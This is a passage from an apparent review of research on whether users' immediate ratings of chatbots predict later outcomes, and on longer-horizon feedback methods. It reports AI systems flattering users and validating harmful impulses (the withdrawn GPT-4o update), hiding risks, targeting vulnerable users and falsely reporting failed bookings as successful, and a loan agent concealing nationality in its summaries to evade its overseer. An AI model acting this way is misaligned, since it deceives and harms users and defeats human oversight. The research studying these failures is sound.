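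Predicted return visits barely distinguished one reply from another. The chosen reply's typical advantage was 0.010 on this measure, compared with 0.140 on a mix of 26 signals, most of them more immediate, such as whether the user expressed an insight or complained. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone also raised predicted retention less than half as much as using the mix, so including nearer outcomes did more to improve the distant one.

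Distant outcomes are weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. If one answer leads to a good result 51% of the time and another 50% of the time, a researcher would need about 39,000 users per answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. In the shop, by contrast, a single purchase can expose a false claim. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out another difficulty: people use chatbots amid many other influences on their lives, which makes it hard to trace a long-term effect to a particular model behaviour.

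A later signal is not automatically a better one, because the choice of outcome matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding replies just for getting users to agree with the chatbot produced nearly all of the predicted gain in retention. Users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. A live trial confirmed that the final version of the chatbot, trained on the full mix, brought more users back. But someone may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it always takes their side.

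### When users find out for themselves

Some users of ordinary chatbots give hindsight ratings unprompted, because they return to the same conversation after acting on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such cases among more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down.

In one group, people had typically sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They gave a thumbs up much less often than users in general. In another group, people had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, with Claude's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. They gave a thumbs up more often than average.

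The first group's low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often put a conversation in that group because the user expressed regret. The study is also observational, and it misses everyone who regretted a message but never came back to say so. The second group's ratings are harder to attribute to the method. Most of these users still held the false belief, so they had lived through the consequences without connecting them to the advice. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study didn't have to make that connection, because the researchers told them whether the product was what they needed.

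## Do immediate ratings predict how people fare later?

People sometimes give high ratings to AI help that leaves them no better off, or worse off. Their ratings seem most reliable when the result comes quickly and is easy to see, and least reliable when they would need to know what would have happened without the help. Few researchers have measured both a first impression and a later result for the same help, and the results they measured range from time spent on a programming task to mental health after a month.

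### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared how fast programmers thought they worked with how fast they actually worked. In the trial, run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task.

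The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they reported.

These developers gave their second estimate after doing all the work, and they still got the direction of the outcome wrong. They knew they had finished each task, but they never did the same task both with and without AI. Similarly, the customer in the simulated shop was happy with a dishwasher because nobody had mentioned the cheaper one.

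The slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by returning developers by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by new recruits by 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. It concludes that AI tools were likely speeding up these developers by late 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

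Self-reports remain hard to trust. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. The survey and the second experiment covered different people and tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much people exaggerate.

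### Which coding assistant do programmers prefer?

Companies can also learn what programmers like by counting how often they accept an assistant's code. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this count shows which assistant saves the most time. It gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Each person used one of seven AI models or worked without AI. Some models suggested code as the person typed, while others answered questions in a chat window.

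People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows the results for the three model types that the researchers tested in both forms:

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
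| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not correlate with performance, but the mismatch is mainly between the two CodeLlama models. Programmers preferred GPT-3.5 to both, and it also saved them the most time. They rated the larger CodeLlama lower than the smaller one, although people who used its chat version finished tasks about 23% faster. The differences in accepted and copied code between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. It is therefore safer to say that programmers' choices did not reflect a real difference in speed than that they favored the model with slower task times.

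Programmers' comments suggest some reasons. In more than half of the comments about the larger CodeLlama's suggestions, programmers complained that the model lacked context, compared with about a third for the smaller one. The larger model's chat replies also took about ten seconds instead of five. Users notice that delay at once, even though it had no significant effect on their performance.

Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, so Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the time savings. For these short tasks, a minute of follow-up was enough to correct a misleading first signal, but the tenant would have to wait months for an equally useful sign.

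### Flattering advice and willingness to apologise

Raters' preference for agreement appears in preference data and could also affect how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes. The researchers adapted the disputes from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

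Participants then rated the response, how far they felt in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares flattering responses with critical ones:

| Experiment | Quality rating | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +9% | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +15% | +43% | −21% |
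| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +9% | +25% | −10% |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical response, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Participants also trusted the flattering source more and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, people rated the same responses lower when they thought an AI had written them, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

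Cheng and colleagues measured everything in one session, so they could not compare participants' impressions with later outcomes. Willingness to apologise is closer to a consequence than a quality rating is, but they did not check whether participants apologised or whether their relationships improved.

It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor disputes, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral response. The researchers found that people often took a neutral response as support.

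### What changed over several weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks. Each participant talked to one version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions ranged from warm and personal to cold and formal. The researchers created them with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

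In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points, because participants had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. The first ratings correctly predicted which versions would be ahead at the end but overestimated their lead.

That exaggeration could affect training. Suppose each group's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, an assumed figure. On the first day, a randomly chosen user of a warm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of a cold version about 62% of the time. By the twentieth session, this would fall to 55%. A reward model trained on choices in these proportions would score the warm version 0.50 points above the cold one with the first-day choices, and 0.18 points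 above it with the twentieth-session choices.

Neither figure would reflect a benefit to users' health, because after a month the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. For emotional health, the confidence interval excludes effects larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

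When asked how *helpful* the chatbot was, though, participants rated the warm and cold versions almost equally, and this didn't change significantly over the month. These ratings matched the lack of a health benefit better than the engagement ratings did. Raters asked to choose the more helpful answer may therefore look further ahead than raters asked to choose the one they enjoy more.

Helpfulness ratings fell faster when people discussed personal problems than when they discussed politics, by 0.28 points per session, or about 5 points over the month. Those who discussed personal problems also finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

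A shorter study also suggests that a single session is too early to judge a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How useful, competent and close they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

First impressions can also be too negative. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Judging the conversations by users' mood at the end would have marked down the personal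 advice for a temporary effect.

About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they later followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Participants' intention to follow the advice, recorded right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they did. Their ratings of its value and safety did not detectably improve the prediction. People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being, even when the advice was about hobbies, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. The personal advice brought no extra long-term benefit, so the study could not test whether participants can predict one.

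Other chatbots have had lasting effects. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. After a month, their scores on a distress scale had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in a control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with students, found small reductions in loneliness and small gains in belonging.

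Users would have trouble detecting such benefits even with hindsight, because they can't observe how they would have felt without the session. Someone whose distress falls by ten points after a breakup may credit the chatbot with the whole drop, although the control group's results suggest that about seven of those points would have come with time. Researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect by comparing groups.

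### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests. It withdrew the update days later for being too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

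In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

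Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by assigning them to different people. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which suggested that people liked the new model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release. The company gave more weight to users' positive response than to the testers' doubts, which it later called "the wrong call".

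The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI noticed the problem partly through user feedback, so users' reactions were still useful once many more people had used the model for a few days. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block future releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. However, people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that has harmed them.

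This case is weaker evidence about hired raters than it first appears. OpenAI hasn't published the test scores, measured publicly how many people the update harmed, or explained what the main reward signal was based on. If that signal came partly from hired raters' comparisons, those comparisons may have been limiting the sycophancy that users' own ratings encouraged.

### When first impressions are reliable

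Negative feedback may be more informative than positive feedback. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can easily recognise a reply that ignores their question or code that doesn't run. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may also give one to a bad answer whose faults haven't shown yet.

Ratings from Claude users fit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, consistently across subjects. If users had noticed and disliked the risk, they should have given lower ratings, as people did when they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

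These ratings are limited evidence because each one covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different response. Severe cases were also rare. Even the most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

Fast, visible results help in the programming study too, where a minute was enough to show which suggestions programmers kept. In the simulated shop, immediate satisfaction matched the quality of people's purchases only for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Ratings may therefore also be more reliable when the system being rated hasn't learned to exploit them.

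The developers in METR's study saw the results of their work quickly and could have timed it, but they still misjudged the effect of AI because they didn't know how long the tasks would have taken without it. People can check directly whether a product has a promised feature, but whether AI saved time, or a chatbot helped someone recover from a breakup, depends on what would have happened otherwise.

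The tenant's case involves all of these difficulties. If the chatbot drafts a letter to the landlord, the tenant can immediately check the dates and the amount of the deposit. The tenant will find out in a few months whether the landlord pays, but may never find out whether the landlord would have paid without the letter. Even a rating given after the money arrives could therefore give the chatbot too much credit.

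No one has systematically tested these conditions by comparing ratings across tasks whose results differ in how soon they appear, how visible they are and how easy they are to check. The pattern comes from a handful of studies that also differed in their models, participants and questions.

### Users and hired raters

Most people in these studies were judging help with their own work, purchases or relationships. A hired rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question and has less reason to enjoy hearing that the user is right. But they also know less about the situation and aren't affected by the result, so it isn't obvious whose first impressions would be more accurate.

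Cheng and colleagues' test with imagined disputes comes closest to a hired rater's job. Participants judged a written response about a dispute that wasn't their own, and they still rated flattering responses more highly. But the researchers asked them to imagine being the user and showed each of them only one response. Flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a rater might notice that omission when reading both versions side by side.

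Participants in the other experiments didn't choose between two answers either. Kirk's participants each used one version of the chatbot, Mozannar's programmers each used one assistant, and METR's developers judged how AI affected their own speed. OpenAI's tests did include side-by-side preferences, but the company didn't publish them separately from its other measures. These studies show that people's impressions can differ from their results, but they can't show whether comparing single answers makes the difference larger or smaller.

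## Can raters judge over a longer span, and what would it cost?

Raters can judge over a longer span if developers continue the conversation before asking for a choice, or word the question so that raters think ahead. Chatbots trained on such judgements have asked more useful questions and done better in long conversations. But language models supplied the training labels in the main chatbot experiments, and the longer span usually ended with the conversation, before the user had acted on any advice. Longer judgements cost more, and training on them can reward a chatbot for manipulating the user.

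### Continuing each answer by one exchange

Raters who see only a clarifying question have to guess how useful it will be. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose letting raters find out. Their procedure, which produces what they call *double-turn* preferences, has four steps:

1. Several raters read the same message and the candidate answers, some of which are clarifying questions.
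2. Each rater replies to each clarifying question according to how they understood the message.
3. The chatbot gives a final answer to each reply.
4. Raters prefer the candidates that led to the answer they wanted, and the candidate that satisfied the most raters wins. A direct answer wins ties, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

Suppose five raters receive a question about "football", and three take it to mean soccer while two take it to mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies all five if the chatbot then answers correctly, so asking is preferred. Raters who saw only the two candidate responses might well have picked the soccer answer, because it contains an answer. But if the chatbot can't answer questions about American football, asking also satisfies only the three who meant soccer,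 and the direct answer is preferred when the two tie.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, using datasets that list the answers different people considered correct. A language model simulated one user for each distinct answer. The table shows the F1 scores of three small models when they always asked a clarifying question first. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model gives the answers users wanted without adding wrong ones.

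| Labels used to compare clarifying questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Scores from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The longer span may not explain the whole improvement. The single-turn reward model was an existing one trained on general preferences, whereas the double-turn labels came from checking final answers against the correct ones. The simulated users also knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that stated it, but a reply could still contain a hint, which may be why asking for clarification helped even when a question had only one meaning. A tenant who asks whether they can withhold rent doesn't know the answer, so they can't hint at it.

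Another version of the chatbot could choose between asking a question and answering. When built on Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected from choosing at random in the same proportions. So the models learned more from the labels about what to ask than about when to ask.

### Comparing whole conversations

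A rater can compare two finished conversations instead of continuing a single answer. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that the quality of an answer can change dramatically depending on what the chatbot does later. For example, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until the rest of the negotiation shows that it was part of a strategy.

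Their main test was a simulated lesson. One model played a teacher and another played a student. The student learned best in a particular way, such as through discussion, and the teacher had to discover what it was. Google's Gemini read two complete lessons and chose the better one. For comparison, the researchers collected two kinds of single-turn label. In one, the judge compared two possible replies and predicted their effect on the whole lesson. In the other, the researchers continued the lesson from each reply to the end before the judge chose.

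Whole-lesson labels worked best. Gemini compared a teacher model trained on these labels with one trained on predicted effects, both using the same basic RLHF method. It chose the first 55% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters and 82% of the time when they had 3 billion. A new training method that repeatedly compares the model's latest conversations with one another raised these figures to 72% and more than 90%.

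Continuing both replies to the end of the lesson did no better than asking the judge to predict their effect. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the teacher trained on predictions 51.5% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels from the continued lessons go out of date, because they reflect how the old teacher would have continued and the teacher changes during training. These labels also compare only replies at the same point in the same lesson, so they can't show whether a completely different approach would have been better.

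Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluations of these teachers, so the results measure how well each method trained the models to match Gemini's preferences. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that this was the goal. Nobody tested whether a human student would have learned more.

### Averaging over simulated futures

*CollabLLM* turns the same idea into a score for a single answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a language model play the user, continue the conversation several times from a candidate answer, and average the quality of the resulting conversations. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the answer, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the *multiturn-aware reward* is

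$$\mathrm{MR}(y\mid h,g)=E_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid h,y)}\big[R^*(h,y,f\mid g)\big]$$

$P$ gives the probability of each continuation, and $R^*$ scores the complete conversation. One part of $R^*$ measures success, such as whether the final program passes its tests. The other adds points for an engaging conversation, as judged by a language model, and subtracts points for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The researchers limit the number of turns in each continuation to save computing time.

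In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. Answer A supplies code, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't request. Answer B asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. Both answers scored zero on immediate success because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for B, especially when the simulation ran for two or three more turns, and B led to a program that passed every test.

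Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document, such as a blog post, with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose, so a comparison that stopped early would have missed part of the difference. People still rated their own documents as soon as they finished, and a later reader might have judged them differently.

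The training also made the assistant ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked in 28% of cases where the question was clear, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information.

### Asking raters to look ahead

A cheaper option is to keep the usual comparison and change the instructions. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), people chatting with two models at once chose between replies by answering, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?"

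In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether wording and training change how people choose. Participants compared short clips from a version of the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used to study regret. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge clips by the reward earned within them, and others to judge by regret, which also depends on what the clip makes possible later.

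| Method | People per group | Shift towards immediate reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each clip | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach them in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage foresight, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to focus people on the present. Only the second question had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did move people towards judging by regret, although the researchers had designed it to encourage a slightly different way of judging.

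It may have been hard to make people more far-sighted because they were already looking ahead. Even without training, their choices matched what regret would predict fairly well. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and applied it in another also reported more trouble focusing. The researchers suspect that the calculations tired them out, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

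These groups were very small, and the statistical tests counted individual choices rather than people, so the *p*-values may overstate how certain the results are. The participants also knew the rules and rewards of the game. Better wording could remind a rater to consider the landlord's reaction, but the rater still wouldn't know what that reaction would be. Similarly, in the lesson experiment, a judge asked to predict the effect of each reply produced less useful labels than one that read complete lessons.

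### Paying for longer judgements

Suppose a rater needs one minute to compare two answers and eight minutes to compare two conversations. At an invented wage of 20 dollars an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost:

| | One minute each | Eight minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Rater time | 167 hours | 1,333 hours |
| Wages | $3,333 | $26,667 |
| Labels from a fixed budget of 167 hours | 10,000 | 1,250 |

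Longer comparisons are worthwhile only if they improve raters' accuracy enough to make up for having fewer labels. Suppose raters who see only the answers pick the more beneficial one 52% of the time. If errors are random, the number of labels needed to identify the better answer is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the raters' lead over 50%. To do as well with an eighth as many labels, raters who see whole conversations would need a lead about 2.8 times as large, which means being right at least 55.7% of the time. If they were right 60% of the time, 1,250 of their labels would be more informative than 10,000 from raters who see only the answers.

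No number of short comparisons will help when most raters prefer the worse answer, as they did in the television example.

Eight minutes is enough only if the conversations already exist. Wu and colleagues paid people 10 dollars per conversation, which took 28.4 minutes on average, including breaks. At that rate, producing two new conversations for each of 10,000 comparisons would take almost 9,500 hours and cost 200,000 dollars before anyone compared them. That is still less than half the estimated 470,000 dollars for adding a minute to each of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons.

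Using a simulated user avoids most of these wages but takes computing time. Continuing both answers in 10,000 comparisons three times, for two turns each time, means generating 120,000 extra turns. A person or another model then has to judge them.

Judging a complete conversation can also be cheaper than judging every turn in it. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) found that rating 400 conversations turn by turn was about ten times as expensive as rating each one as a whole. Turn-by-turn rating typically took about 20 minutes per conversation. A company that already has many conversations could save money by collecting one judgement per conversation, but it would get far fewer labels and wouldn't know which answers were responsible for each judgement.

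### Which answer caused the result?

A tenant may get nine good answers and one bad one over ten turns of advice, then lose the deposit. If a rater marks down the whole conversation, training can discourage the good answers along with the bad one.

The other turns also make the effect of any one answer harder to detect. Suppose one answer is a point better than another, enough to win 73% of direct comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. If each answer instead appears in a separate ten-turn conversation, and each of the other nine turns randomly adds or subtracts about a point, the conversation with the better answer wins only about 59% of the time. A developer would need roughly eight times as many labels to detect the difference with the same confidence, and each label would take longer.

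Future-turn labelling and CollabLLM reduce this problem by starting both continuations from the same point, so the conversations differ only in the answer and what follows it. Other researchers divide credit for the final result among the turns. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) warns that rewards given only at the end of a conversation make training inefficient and can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Its method learns a score for each turn from the final results. In maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, this worked better than using the final results alone.

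*MIMESIS* (October 2026) uses the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual answers. These notes guide the chatbot during training, but the chatbot still generates its answers from the visible conversation alone. Such notes could identify which answer confused the tenant, if the simulated tenant reacts as a real one would.

### When the simulated user is wrong

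Training against an unrealistic simulated user can produce a chatbot that pleases only that user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act like a user. Another had learned to imitate users from many real conversations.

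In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users won 58.1%. Rewards rose during training for both, so a developer who looked only at rewards would have thought both had improved.

Models role-playing as users tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, while real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger role-playing model didn't clearly produce a better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real conversations did. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding.

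CollabLLM also relied on a role-playing model, yet people preferred the resulting model. Its training tasks had reference solutions, and the people in its study all wrote documents, which was close to one of the training tasks. Role-playing may therefore be good enough for some narrow tasks.

Simulated users can be poor judges as well as unrealistic writers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators consistently gave more positive feedback. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users estimate performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups. A simulated tenant who is always grateful won't expose advice that a real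 tenant would find useless.

A simulated user's mistakes about what satisfies people matter more when the simulator also supplies the reward. In most earlier work a separate model judged the conversation, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward directly from the simulator's internal states. A chatbot trained this way could probably get a higher reward by exploiting any of those mistakes.

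### Asking users weeks later

Delayed surveys don't need a simulator and can measure what happens after the conversation ends. A company could ask the tenant after three months whether they got the deposit back and whether the advice had helped.

Little research shows when to ask people about longer-term effects. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes regular surveys of newsletter readers, and points out that surveys can measure long-term effects that clicks miss, such as whether a reader has developed new interests. But its review of research on recommendation systems found little or nothing on how users' experience changes over time, or on how long a change takes to have an effect. The team was also considering whether it would have to pay readers to respond. A low response rate could bias the labels, because people who ignore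 a survey may have had different results from those who answer.

Companies can instead look for early signs of a later outcome, but these may be weak. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured how positive or negative programmers sounded in their messages to a coding assistant over four weeks. Tone had a correlation of 0.15 with whether they used the assistant again in the following four weeks, so it accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

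### The danger of rewarding long-term results

A chatbot trained to earn high ratings over a whole conversation can benefit from changing the user. Suppose a tenant asks about their deposit, and the chatbot can answer calmly or exaggerate how ruthless the landlord is. The calm answer earns a rating of 0.5 now and 0.5 on the next turn. The alarming answer earns 0.3 now, but the frightened tenant is so grateful for reassurance that the next turn earns 0.9.

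If training counts only the current rating, the calm answer wins by 0.5 to 0.3. If it counts both turns equally, the alarming answer wins by 1.2 to 1.0. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the alarming answer wins whenever

$$0.3+0.9\gamma>0.5+0.5\gamma$$

which means whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed something similar in two-turn conversations. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but argue that a chatbot could learn to target the few people who would react this way. In another experiment,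 with simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in vulnerable users, even when they were just 2% of all users.

The same study gives no direct evidence that training over more steps makes manipulation worse. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. The chatbot already learned harmful behaviour in short conversations. For example, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave a good rating straight away.

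Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases and backfired in others. Once the filter removed lies about successful bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

### Two different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues respond to this danger by separating how far ahead the overseer looks from how far ahead the model can benefit. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, their method, MONA, maximises only

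$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. If the overseer recognises that frightening the tenant is harmful, the alarming answer gets a low $r^A$. The tenant's gratitude on the next turn can't make up for it, because that rating no longer counts towards the choice of the earlier answer.

The methods in this section combine the two horizons in different ways:

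| Method | What the judge considers | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single-turn comparison | The answers, plus any forecast the rater makes | Score of the current answer |
| Future-turn labelling | The result of one more exchange | Score of the current answer |
| CollabLLM | Simulated continuations | Score of the current answer |
| Whole-conversation comparison | Two finished conversations | Result of the whole conversation |
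| MONA | A forecast of the action's long-term value | Score of the current action |

Future-turn labelling and CollabLLM score one answer at a time, but the score depends on later turns, so a model can still gain by influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that handled loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

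With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and based its decision on the tone. MONA prevented this when approval came from a judge who read only the summary. But when the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the result, the hidden signals returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank simulated outcomes among the less safe sources of approval, especially when an AI continues the task in the simulation. They prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without observing what follows.

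### Replies to the case for forecasts

In Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, customers relying on forecasts rewarded false claims until hindsight exposed them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, but they expect using it to be riskier with future systems that have superhuman abilities. They would rather keep forecasts and improve them, for example by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. These methods also have risks, because traders in the loan example might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without warning anyone.

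Relying on forecasts can also make a model less capable. In a game of Go against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. In a small simulated world where an agent could block a camera to earn extra rewards, counting rewards over more steps during training generally improved performance but also made cheating more likely. Developers can compromise by counting rewards for a fixed number of steps and using the overseer's forecast for everything after that.

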